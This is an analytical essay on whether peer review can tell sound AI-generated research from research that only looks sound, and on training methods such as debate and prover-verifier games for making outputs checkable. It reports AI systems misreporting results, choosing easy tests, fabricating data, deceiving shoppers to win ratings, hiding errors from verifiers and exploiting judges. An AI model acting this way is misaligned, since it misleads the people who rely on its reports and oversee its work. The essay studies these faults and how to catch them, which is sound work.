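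In the other project, on the personas that language models adopt, the agent had planned to explore for more than a day and a half and compare three methods. It got some promising results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents consulted AI reviewers as they worked, and the reviewers pointed out many of the weaknesses that the human experts later criticized. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, which made the papers more defensible but didn't fix the experiments.

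The investigators found no invented results in these papers, unlike in those that Beel and colleagues examined. Subordinate agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught the error each time. The agents also dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Two small studies of different systems can't establish a trend, but they suggest that checking for made-up numbers is no longer enough, because a paper can report its experiments accurately and still draw a conclusion they don't support.

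The papers weren't persuasive either. The graders complained that the writing was dense and heavily hedged. Both papers also exceeded the conference's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. A system trained specifically to satisfy reviewers might have avoided these faults.

The test covered two questions, and the graders had their own preferred approaches and knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues say that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, which could have affected how they designed and interpreted the test. They released most of their materials so that others can check their work, and repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which had many of the same problems. They plan to test newer models.

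### What an acceptance is evidence of

Acceptance is some evidence of quality, because bad papers are less likely to be accepted. In the FARS reviews, integrity problems were far more common in papers that reviewers rated poorly, but those reviewers could inspect the code. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line, and they often don't see how the authors chose which results to report.

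Some flaws, such as the overlap in The AI Scientist's data, can't be found in the manuscript. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, describe an audit by Luo and colleagues of two automated research systems. The audit found faults such as test data leaking into training and results that the system had selected after seeing them. In a dataset built for the audit, an auditor with only the manuscript detected flaws with 53.7% accuracy, which rose to 81.5% with the files from the research.

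An acceptance is even weaker evidence of how reliable the system is. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rejections. If Analemma had published only the 16 papers that averaged 6, its system would have appeared to have a perfect record, even though about 89% of its reviewed papers fell short of that score.

To judge a system, people need to know how many papers it wrote, how the developers chose which to submit, and what people found when they checked the code. Sakana's team disclosed most of this, including flaws in its own paper.

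### Invented citations in human papers

Reviewers also accept flawed papers from people who write with AI. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text and checking citations, examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. It found at least 100 invented citations across 51 of them, according to The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference*. One paper cited work by "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another had 15 invented references. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

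GPTZero confirmed invented citations in 51 papers, about 1% of those it examined. It looked only at accepted papers, so we can't tell from its count how many such papers reviewers caught. The company also has a product to promote, although anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

A paper with an invented citation may still report a sound experiment. But the citation shows that neither the authors nor the reviewers tried to open the cited paper, and they may not have checked other things either. The Decoder notes that GPTZero did not look for false claims in the papers' findings, which would take far more work.

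### Does good writing still signal good research?

Readers have long used the quality of a paper's writing as a clue to the quality of its research. Clear, sophisticated prose used to take time and skill, so authors who managed it were more likely to have been careful elsewhere. Language models make such prose easy to produce, so it could stop being a sign of careful research.

In a 2025 article in Science, Kusumegi and colleagues compared writing complexity with quality in a large collection of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. They used patterns in the text to identify papers probably written with help from language models, and measured quality by whether a journal or conference later published the work. More complex writing went with higher quality in papers written without such help, but with lower quality in papers written with it. Someone who still reads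 sophisticated language as a good sign could therefore favor the weaker papers.

This measure of quality depends on peer reviewers, who may be impressed by polished writing. The method also can't show that AI made any particular paper worse, because hurried authors may both use more AI and do weaker research.

The editors of the management journal Organization Science looked for similar changes in 6,957 papers submitted between January 2021 and February 2026. Cohen summarizes their analysis in *AI is flooding peer review*. Submissions rose by 42% after the release of ChatGPT. The editors used the program Pangram to estimate how much of each paper AI had written, and found that papers with more AI writing were harder to read (a correlation of −0.4). These papers also used more jargon and abstract nouns, though they had less hedging and were more specific. By January 2026, the average readability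 of submissions was 1.28 standard deviations lower than five years earlier.

Papers with more AI writing did worse with editors and reviewers. After ChatGPT's release, the journal invited authors to revise 11.9% of papers with up to 15% AI writing, compared with 3.2% of those with 70% or more. This fits the experiments in which readers thought less of authors who used needlessly long words. It also suggests that AI prose, or at least this kind, did not easily fool reviewers at this journal.

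Dense writing may be only a temporary sign that AI wrote a paper. The analysis probably includes many papers written with older models, whose style is easier to recognize, and newer models may write more readably. If so, reviewers will lose a clue that helps them spot hurried work, while the weaknesses in the research remain. Pangram also misclassifies some individual papers, so the results are more reliable for large groups.

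Catching weak papers took more work, so the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to about 60. Journals that can't add people may have to check each paper less carefully.

Liu and colleagues use a mathematical model to explore where this could lead. Authors choose between work aimed at getting accepted and riskier exploratory work. Reviewers choose between quick judgments based on surface signs and careful checking. Let $x$ be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and $y$ the share of reviews that are quick. The advantages of these two choices over their alternatives are

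$$D_A = \alpha + \beta y, \qquad D_R = \gamma + \kappa x$$

Quick reviewing makes aiming for acceptance more worthwhile, so $\beta$ is positive. Papers that take little effort to produce add to reviewers' workload and make quick reviewing more attractive, so $\kappa$ is positive too. If $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 2$, aiming for acceptance is worthwhile only when more than half of reviews are quick. With similar numbers for reviewers, a field can settle into either careful reviewing of exploratory work or quick reviewing of work designed to pass. In the second state, an author or reviewer who changes course alone ends up worse off.

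Liu and colleagues used illustrative numbers, not estimates from real conferences, so we can't tell from the model whether any field is close to this point. The model does suggest that temporary support for careful reviewing could have a lasting effect if it moves the field past the point where careful reviewing and exploratory work become worthwhile again.

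## Can reviewers tell sound research from research that looks sound?

Reviewers have a limited ability to tell sound research from research that only looks sound, especially when they see only the finished paper. Human committees often disagree about the same submission, and an automated reviewer that seemed about as accurate as people accepted roughly half of the papers a conference had rejected. Faults in how the research was done are much easier to find with the code and logs. The evidence from mathematics is more encouraging, as an AI checker found far fewer serious errors in recent papers than in earlier ones, though the reason isn't clear.

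### How often human reviewers agree

The best way to test reviewers would be to give them papers already known to be sound or unsound and count their mistakes. Conferences seldom know which of their submissions are unsound, so researchers usually measure whether reviewers agree with one another. In 2021 NeurIPS sent about 10% of its submissions, chosen at random, to two independent committees. Lu and colleagues use the results as the human baseline in their paper on The AI Scientist. If we treat one committee's decisions as correct, the other accepted 17% of the papers it should have rejected and rejected 52% of the papers it should have accepted.

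These rates imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. Committees choosing a quarter at random would have had error rates of 25% and 75%, so the real committees did better than chance. Still, one committee would have rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

The 17% is a false positive rate only relative to another committee's decisions. Two committees can agree because both missed a fault that doesn't show in the manuscript, and they can disagree about how important a sound paper is. Evidence about soundness itself is less reassuring. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *FLAWS* that expert reviewers in controlled studies have missed major errors and still recommended acceptance.

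### An automated reviewer that accepts too much

Lu and colleagues needed to score many AI-written papers, so they built the Automated Reviewer. It uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of a paper following NeurIPS guidelines, then combines them into a decision, as a committee chair would. The researchers compared its decisions with those of ICLR, which publishes both rejections and acceptances. They used 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024 and a separate set from 2025 that the model could not have seen in training.

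| | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human committees, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 papers | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Automated Reviewer, 2025 papers | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Random decisions, 2025 papers | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Balanced accuracy is 1 minus the average of the false positive and false negative rates. By this measure the Automated Reviewer did as well as people, as Lu and colleagues emphasize. But people and the Automated Reviewer make opposite mistakes, which doesn't show in the average. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer's false positive rate matched the human false negative rate, and vice versa. It recognized most of the papers ICLR had accepted, but did no better than chance on the ones ICLR had rejected.

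Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and 25 deserve to get in. At the human rates, a committee would accept 12 of those 25 and 13 of the other 75. At its 2025 rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 21 of the 25 and 39 of the other 75, so it should have rejected nearly two thirds of the papers it accepted.

Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beat human reviewers on the F1 score, which combines the share of acceptances that were right with the share of good papers accepted. On the 2025 papers it scored 0.67, compared with 0.49 for people. But a lenient reviewer can get a high F1 score when a sample contains many good papers. ICLR had accepted 44% of the papers in the 2025 sample, so a reviewer that accepted everything would have scored about 0.61. Lu and colleagues say the comparison with people isn't exact, because the NeurIPS and ICLR papers came from different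 pools.

The high false positive rate is partly due to leniency, which the researchers could reduce by setting a stricter threshold, though the tool would then reject more good papers. But the tool was meant to judge a system that writes mostly weak papers, so it needed to be good at recognizing them.

### Do newer models write better papers?

The evidence that The AI Scientist is improving also comes from the Automated Reviewer. Lu and colleagues used it to score papers that the system wrote with models released between 2023 and 2025. Papers written with newer models scored higher, and release date explained about half of the variation in scores. Scores also rose when the system had more computing power for its experiments. Lu and colleagues conclude that future versions will be substantially more capable.

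Random scores would not rise steadily, so something that the Automated Reviewer rewards must have improved. The research may have improved, but the reviewer was given only the finished document, and newer models may also write more smoothly, lay out papers better and leave fewer sections unfinished. Those changes could have raised scores even if the experiments were no sounder.

There are two further reasons for doubt. First, Lu and colleagues checked the Automated Reviewer against conference submissions, presumably written mostly by people, and good writing may be a weaker sign of good research when a machine produced both. Second, even the recent AI-written papers on average only approached the borderline for workshop acceptance, so most of the scores come from the range where the reviewer performs worst.

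Experts could test whether the papers are sounder by checking the code and logs for a random sample written with older and newer models, without knowing which model wrote which. The workshop acceptance can't replace this test because it concerns one paper that people had selected.

### Faults that the manuscript hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *The more you automate, the less you see*, looked for faults in how AI systems do research. They tested Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist on a problem they had invented, so that the models could not have met it in training. The task was to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of colored shapes. For example, the rule might accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's 2025 preprint of the study gives detailed results for four kinds of fault:

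- Choosing easy tests: the systems had to pick 4 of 20 datasets. The easiest group made up 18% of The AI Scientist's choices when it had no information about earlier results, and 47% when it could see the best previous score on each dataset. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list.
- Leaking test data into training: the researchers gave 20% or 30% of the test examples the wrong answer, so an honest method should score at most about 80% or 70%. They found no clear evidence that either system had trained on the test data. But in 5 of 20 runs The AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of those runs reported 100% accuracy. The final papers sometimes didn't mention the change.
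- Misusing metrics: the systems could use two equally valid ways of scoring. Neither seemed to pick the more flattering one on purpose. However, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which one the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist sometimes replaced both with a measure of its own.
- Selecting after the fact: a language model inside each system decides which experiments to take further, and it can see the test results, which researchers are supposed to save for a final check. Luo and colleagues gave each system five experiments, then reversed the order of their test results and left the training results alone. The AI Scientist had never picked the experiment with the worst training results. After the reversal it picked that one 49% of the time.

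Selecting results after the fact is like rolling a die many times and reporting the highest roll. A reader who sees only the reported result can't tell that it is partly luck.

The last part of this study produced the audit figures that Liu and colleagues quoted, 53.7% accuracy with the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the code and logs. A language model checked a set of examples for these faults and for undisclosed changes to the data. Half the examples were faulty, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

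The comparison is only indirect evidence about human reviewers, because the auditor was a language model with written rules for each fault. The researchers also planted some of the faults. To create a data leak, they changed the code and edited the logs to match. If they left the paper as it was, no one could have found the leak by reading it. But the systems produced other faults on their own, such as choosing easy tests, and the extra records helped the auditor find those too.

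With an accuracy of 81.5%, the auditor would also raise many false alarms if faults were rare. Suppose 10 of 100 papers had a fault, and the auditor was equally accurate on sound and faulty papers. It would catch about 8 of the faulty papers and wrongly flag about 17 sound ones, so someone would still have to check each report.

Reviewers that judge only the text are also open to manipulation. Liu and colleagues cite research in which automated reviewers gave fabricated papers scores high enough for acceptance. Luo and colleagues cite studies in which rewording a paper's abstract or text swayed such reviewers.

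### Finding errors on the page

A careful enough reader could find some errors from the manuscript alone. To measure how often AI models find such errors, Xi and colleagues had language models insert errors into papers accepted at ICML 2025, another leading machine learning conference. Each error would invalidate one of the paper's main claims, and the process produced 713 paper-error pairs. Five models then listed the passages in each paper most likely to contain the error.

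GPT-5 did best, with the error among its top three passages 19.2% of the time and among its top ten 39.1% of the time. It had written 265 of the errors, which may have given it an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only about a fifth of the errors in ten attempts. A reviewer who checked ten passages in every paper would still have missed most of the errors. Newer models have replaced all five, so these scores probably understate what AI can do now.

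An AI reviewer's instructions also matter. Xi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled when asked to review 13 papers with deliberate errors, but did better when asked specifically to look for errors. Asking for an overall verdict, as the Automated Reviewer's instructions do, may therefore be a poor way to find out whether a paper is sound.

Inserted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones researchers make. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, built a checker based on GPT-5 to look for real mistakes in published AI papers. Nobody has a list of those mistakes in advance, so someone has to confirm each mistake the checker reports.

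### Counterexamples in mathematics

Mistakes are easier to confirm in mathematics because a counterexample can disprove a claim, however convincing its proof looks. For instance, the claim that every prime number is odd is false because 2 is both prime and even.

Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a search for counterexamples in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from papers that mathematicians had posted online, and look for cases that broke them. They classified the errors by severity after verifying each counterexample:

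| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Gap in the wording, but clear intent | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The last row represents about 39 papers with major errors in the earlier period and 2 in the later one. At the earlier rate, about eight of the later papers would have had major errors, and the probability of seeing two or fewer would be only about 1%. Minor errors also fell by almost half, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

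Gehrunger thinks the likely reason is that some authors now run their drafts through an AI model and fix the problems it finds. Many colleagues have told him that they do this. If he is right, AI is making papers sounder as well as more polished.

But his explanation requires many authors to be doing this. Over a quarter of papers from the later period acknowledged using AI. Even if those papers had contained no major errors and the rest had contained them at the earlier rate, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 4.4%. Either many other authors checked their work with AI without saying so, or something else contributed to the drop.

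Gehrunger also suggests that newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. If so, some of the apparent improvement isn't real. Checking drafts with AI could have a similar effect, because authors who revise until a model finds nothing wrong remove only the errors that models can find. A later check by a similar model would then make the papers look sounder than they are. But a valid counterexample, unlike a reader's rating, shows a real error, so authors who respond to one properly do improve the paper.

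Other differences between the two groups could matter too. The later sample may have had a different mix of subjects, or GPT-6.1 Sol may have seen some of the older papers and their corrections in training. Having experts check a random sample from both periods would help to separate these explanations, as would formal proof, in which a computer program verifies every step.

Failing to find a counterexample doesn't show that a paper is sound. The theorem may still be false, or it may be true but have a faulty proof. Most machine learning experiments have no equivalent of a counterexample, so checking them usually means inspecting the code or rerunning it.

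### What conferences ask for

Luo and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that journals and conferences still judge mainly the manuscript, and occasionally the code. They recommend that organizers require complete logs and code for any research that an AI system did on its own. AAAI, a major AI conference, added AI-written reviews alongside human ones for its 2026 meeting. These give authors another opinion, but they won't uncover a hidden fault if the AI reviewer sees only the paper.

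Requiring full records has drawbacks, because logs can be very long and some companies won't want to reveal how their systems work. Luo and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could read the logs, but a dishonest author could still edit them, as the researchers themselves did to plant leaks.

Reviewers also need time to use the records. Liu and colleagues report that ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026 and collected 76,139 reviews. A workload that size could make quick reviewing more tempting, as in their model of authors and reviewers.

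### When careful reviewing pays

In that model, $x$ is the share of authors who aim for acceptance and $y$ is the share of reviews that are quick. Liu and colleagues derive the advantage of aiming for acceptance, $\alpha + \beta y$, from costs and acceptance rates:

$$D_A = \underbrace{(c_T - c_A) + B\Delta_C}_{\alpha} + \underbrace{B(\Delta_M - \Delta_C)}_{\beta}\,y$$

Here $c_T - c_A$ is the extra cost of exploratory work, and $B$ is the value of an acceptance to the author. $\Delta_C$ and $\Delta_M$ are the differences in acceptance rate between the two kinds of paper under careful and quick reviewing, respectively. Authors weigh the savings from the less costly kind of work against its chance of acceptance.

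The advantage of reviewing quickly is $D_R = \gamma + \kappa x$. The constant $\gamma$ is the time saved at the ordinary workload, minus both what the reviewer gains from being accurate and anything they lose by being careless. The term $\kappa x$ is the time saved on the extra workload.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the model with an example in which acceptance is worth 1 to an author, and writing the paper subtracts 0.1 from the author's payoff if it is acceptance-oriented and 0.2 if it is exploratory. Careful reviewers accept 45% of the acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of the exploratory ones, and quick reviewers do the reverse. The author's net gain from aiming for acceptance is therefore $D_A = -0.1 + 0.4y$, where $y$ is the share of reviews that are quick, and it is positive when that share exceeds a quarter. They set the reviewer's net gain from reviewing quickly to $D_R = -0.2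 + 0.4x$, where $x$ is the share of authors who aim for acceptance, and it is positive when that share exceeds half.

The field ends up with exploratory work and careful reviewing if both shares start below these thresholds, and with the opposite if both start above. When only one share starts above its threshold, the outcome depends on whether the field starts above or below a downward-sloping curve through the point where $x$ is 50% and $y$ is 25%. For example, if 30% of authors aim for acceptance and the two groups adapt equally fast, the field tips toward quick reviewing once about 45% of reviews are quick.

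More starting points lead to careful reviewing when reviewers adapt faster relative to authors. Liu and colleagues tried 1,681 starting points, and 532 led to careful reviewing when reviewers and authors adapted equally fast. That number rose to 642 when reviewers adapted four times as fast as authors, and fell to 462 when they adapted a quarter as fast.

The number of accepted papers may not reveal the change. In the example, both outcomes have the same acceptance rate, but the scientific value of the accepted work is 40% lower under quick reviewing. That loss depends on assuming that an acceptance-oriented paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one. If it were worth 1.2 times as much, the accepted work would have more scientific value under quick reviewing.

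Small reforms may not be enough once quick reviewing is established. In the example, people other than the usual reviewers would have to carefully audit more than 75% of submissions to guarantee recovery.

The 75% isn't a target for organizers because the inputs are illustrative. A conference could start by carefully auditing a random sample of submissions and comparing the audit's decisions with those of ordinary reviewers. That would show how much quick reviewing favors work designed to pass, which $\beta$ measures.

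## Can systems be trained for real rather than apparent understandability?

Developers can train systems to produce outputs that people check more accurately, but there is much less evidence that this training helps people learn more from them. The methods replace ratings with signals that are harder to influence through polish, such as an opponent's objections or a learner's test score. These signals are still proxies, and systems can game each one in a different way.

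### A checker that learns from its mistakes

In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a smaller one (the verifier) learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. Kirchner and colleagues ran such a game on grade-school math problems with known answers. Training the verifier had taken about a thousandth of the computing power that went into the prover. Each round had three steps:

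1. The verifier trains on a mixture of right and wrong solutions and learns to score the right ones higher.
2. The prover writes new solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for right solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. The researchers add these solutions to the verifier's training data, so a trick that worked in one round is less likely to work in the next.

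Let $V'$ be the verifier's score for a solution, compared with the average for that problem and role. The reward that worked best was

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

In the helpful role, a convincing solution therefore earns points if it is right and loses points if it is wrong, whereas an ordinary reward model would reward it either way. The formula requires the true answer to every training problem, so the method doesn't directly apply to questions whose answers nobody knows.

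The researchers tested whether solutions that a small model could check were also easier for people to check. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct, and collected 15,983 judgments after excluding four people who did no better than guessing. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from a model trained only to get right answers as on those from the starting model. They judged solutions from the model trained with the game about as accurately as those from the starting model, and that model kept about half of the gain in math ability that training for correctness alone produced. Kim and Lee report that the models' accuracy was 60% after the game and 80% after training for correctness alone.

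The game therefore kept solutions from becoming less legible, but it did not make them easier to check than they were at the start. The experiment also measured only checking. Nobody asked the 75 people to solve a similar problem afterward, so we don't know whether they understood the solutions any better.

The verifier can also learn to recognize style instead of checking the math. In early rounds, the helpful and sneaky solutions differed so much in style that a very small model could tell them apart almost perfectly, though this difference had mostly disappeared by the last round. The size of the verifier matters too. One with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power led to nonsensical solutions, and one as large as the prover did not get harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems.

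The game also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes. In a pilot study, ten people became less accurate at judging this model's solutions over the rounds. This suggests that errors a small verifier misses are also harder for people to spot, but the participants judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the loss of math ability by training two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other, the translator, learns to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their own version of the original game. The 22.3% may exaggerate how much accuracy the original method loses, because their models were much smaller and could not reason before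 writing the solution. They also did not test the translated solutions on people. A translated solution may have little to do with how the solver found the answer, so it could be easy to check without helping anyone predict what the solver will do next.

### Two advisers instead of one

Someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually hears only from that chatbot. Researchers call this arrangement consultancy and compare it with debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that when people judge a single adviser, many of their errors happen because the adviser obscures the relevant evidence, which an opponent in a debate would have a reason to bring up.

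Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested debate on questions about science fiction stories. The models could read the story, but the judges could not. Each question had two possible answers, and single advisers argued for the wrong one half the time. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story. The judges chose correctly at these rates:

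| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

The researchers also optimized the models for persuasion, for instance by generating several arguments and keeping the one that a model of the judge rated highest. With a single adviser, this made model judges less accurate, as expected when optimizing a proxy. In debates, it made them more accurate, because persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer. Optimizing for approval can therefore improve judges' accuracy if an opponent is competing for the same approval.

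The result depends on the checked quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not tell. Even with them, human judges made mistakes, usually because the debater with the right answer argued badly, often by choosing poor quotations.

The judges also had a lot to gain from debate, since they couldn't see the story. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) tried a wider range of tasks with model judges. When the debaters had no hidden text, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes mostly negative results from an experiment in which models debated about code in front of people with no coding experience.

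Two later studies are more encouraging for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who had a single adviser. The debate group started below chance and so had more room to improve, but it finished about nine points ahead.

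Carro and colleagues also tested transfer by having some people read a debate about one claim and then answer a question about a different claim on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as the benefit carrying over, but the rise was not statistically significant. Debate may help people reach the right verdict without teaching them much about the subject.

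Debate helped model judges less, which matters because developers would like to automate the judging. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also describe research in which training models through debate, with a weaker model as judge, improved their math but also taught them to exploit the judge's weaknesses. In another project, debate training reduced reward hacking compared with ordinary training on AI feedback.

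These experiments may exaggerate how much debate would help in everyday use, because a single adviser who is wrong half the time is much worse than a good chatbot. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied how to help people oversee AI that is right most of the time and found it hard to give them meaningful help.

### Critics

Using a critic, a model that looks for faults in an answer, is simpler than running a debate. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), people found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw model-written critiques.

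Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when critics help. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models tested, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. Its false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while it rejected about as many right solutions as before. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

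In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked the work much less often once it had a critic, and treated the critic's opinion as evidence. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, and no people took part. But a person could make the same mistake, rejecting a good answer because of a confident objection they hadn't checked.

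Critics sometimes invent problems, and rewarding them for persuading the judge could make them invent more. The best protection is to make critics give evidence that the judge can test. If a critic says a program fails when a list is empty, the judge can run the program on an empty list, but there is no similar test for the claim that an essay's argument is shallow.

### Rating an answer after its consequences

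The online shop's assistant in *Machine Bullshit* learned to claim that a product had the feature a customer wanted, because customers rated its answer before they could check whether it was true. If they rated the answer after the product arrived, a false claim would probably earn a bad rating.

In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues (2025) had evaluators rate a model's advice after seeing a simulated outcome of following it, because waiting for real consequences would take too long. Training on these delayed ratings left users better off than training on immediate ratings did, in simulations of three advice tasks and in experiments with people, and users remained satisfied.

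This signal is only as good as the simulation. If the simulator believes the advice, the customer's imaginary product will have the feature and the false answer will earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues also say that a simple simulation may miss the long-term consequences of decisions.

Delayed ratings should work better for advice than for explanations. A buyer can recognize a bad purchase once it arrives, but someone who misunderstands how vaccines work may never find out. To make the method work for explanations, developers would have to give readers something that exposes misunderstanding, such as a problem to solve the following week. Whether readers solved the problem would then be more informative than their ratings.

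### Teaching grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it may have learned things about chess that people don't know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted concepts from it and found positions that illustrate them. They tested four top grandmasters on such positions before and after the players studied the concepts, and all four improved.

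The test here is whether people solve more positions, so a polished presentation can't improve the result unless the players learn something. A developer could use the same test to choose what to teach, keeping the concepts that raise players' scores and dropping the rest.

Four players are too few to estimate the size of the benefit, and grandmasters may learn from positions that would baffle most club players. Working through any set of difficult positions might also improve a player's results on the next set. Measuring the effect of the concepts themselves would require a second group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions for the same length of time.

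A system that selected concepts this way could still score well by choosing ones that are easy to learn but of little value. A small refinement of an opening that grandmasters already know might raise their scores more quickly than an unfamiliar idea that takes months to absorb. Developers would need to measure how much a concept adds to a player's strength as well as how quickly players learn it.

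### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct without relying on anyone's impression of it. If someone writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before, and the quality of the prose doesn't affect the result.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They belonged to 372 families of related results and came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given the model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had formal proofs. The next day OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI warned that results without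 formal proofs could contain problems.

A formal proof can still mislead people if the formal statement doesn't mean what they think. For example, a computer would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because no such numbers exist. A model rewarded only for proofs that a computer accepts might learn to add assumptions that make a theorem easy to prove. Somebody who knows the subject has to read the definitions and the statement, though this is usually much less work than reading the whole proof.

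Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) also points out that checking a proof doesn't establish that anyone understands it. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), an independent group of experts that advised OpenAI said the release was only the start of a process, and that people needed time to understand the work and connect it to existing mathematics. OpenAI plans to pay for workshops and conferences to help with this, and has published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 families.

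Formal proof makes it safer to optimize explanations. If a computer has confirmed a theorem, a persuasive explanation can't lead readers to believe a false result. It can still misdescribe why the theorem is true, so mathematicians would need a separate test of whether readers have understood. They could, for instance, ask readers to identify an assumption the proof needs or to prove a similar theorem.

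### Rewarding scores on a comprehension test

The most direct method would be to reward a system for how well people do on a test after studying its artifacts. That would be a better target than ratings, but developers could over-optimize it too.

Suppose an explanation's test score is $s = u + c$. Here $u$ is understanding that carries over to new questions, and $c$ is coaching, meaning help that works only for the questions on the test. If both have a variance of 1 across explanations, the highest-scoring of ten explanations gets an average of 1.09 from understanding and 1.09 from coaching. Choosing by a perfect measure of understanding would give 1.54. (In the earlier toy model, where polish counted for more, choosing by ratings gave 0.69.)

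Training a model on the test score could do more damage, because an explanation can easily coach people for the test. If the test always has the same twenty questions, an explanation that states the answers gets a high score and may teach very little. Derek Muller's physics video stated the answers to some of its test questions.

In the nearest experiment, Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the prover only for its verifier score, whether or not its solutions were right. They trained the prover until fewer than 20% of its solutions were correct, added those solutions to the verifier's training data and started again. The prover generally took longer to go wrong in later rounds, so updating the verifier slowed the over-optimization. But in the pilot study, people judged solutions from later rounds no more accurately than earlier ones. The pilot was small and had design flaws, so it may have missed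 an improvement.

Several safeguards would make a comprehension test harder to game:

- Fresh questions: someone other than the explanation's producer writes new questions after the explanation is finished. Coaching then becomes luck, because an explanation may happen to suit the questions a reader gets. Luck still misleads anyone choosing between explanations, but a producer can't work toward it, and it averages out. If four readers each get their own questions, the variance due to luck drops to 0.25, and the best of ten explanations gets 1.38 from understanding.
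- Transfer: the questions ask about cases that the explanation didn't cover. They also need to vary in form, because a model could learn to prepare readers for one familiar type of question.
- Delay: readers take the test a week or more later, when they are less likely to pass by remembering phrases.
- A comparison group: other readers take the test without the explanation. Otherwise, a system could raise its scores by explaining easy topics that readers already understand.
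- Correct answers from outside the system: people can learn a falsehood thoroughly, as the trainee teachers did from the video about the golf ball's stored force. A test based on the explanation itself would count that as success.

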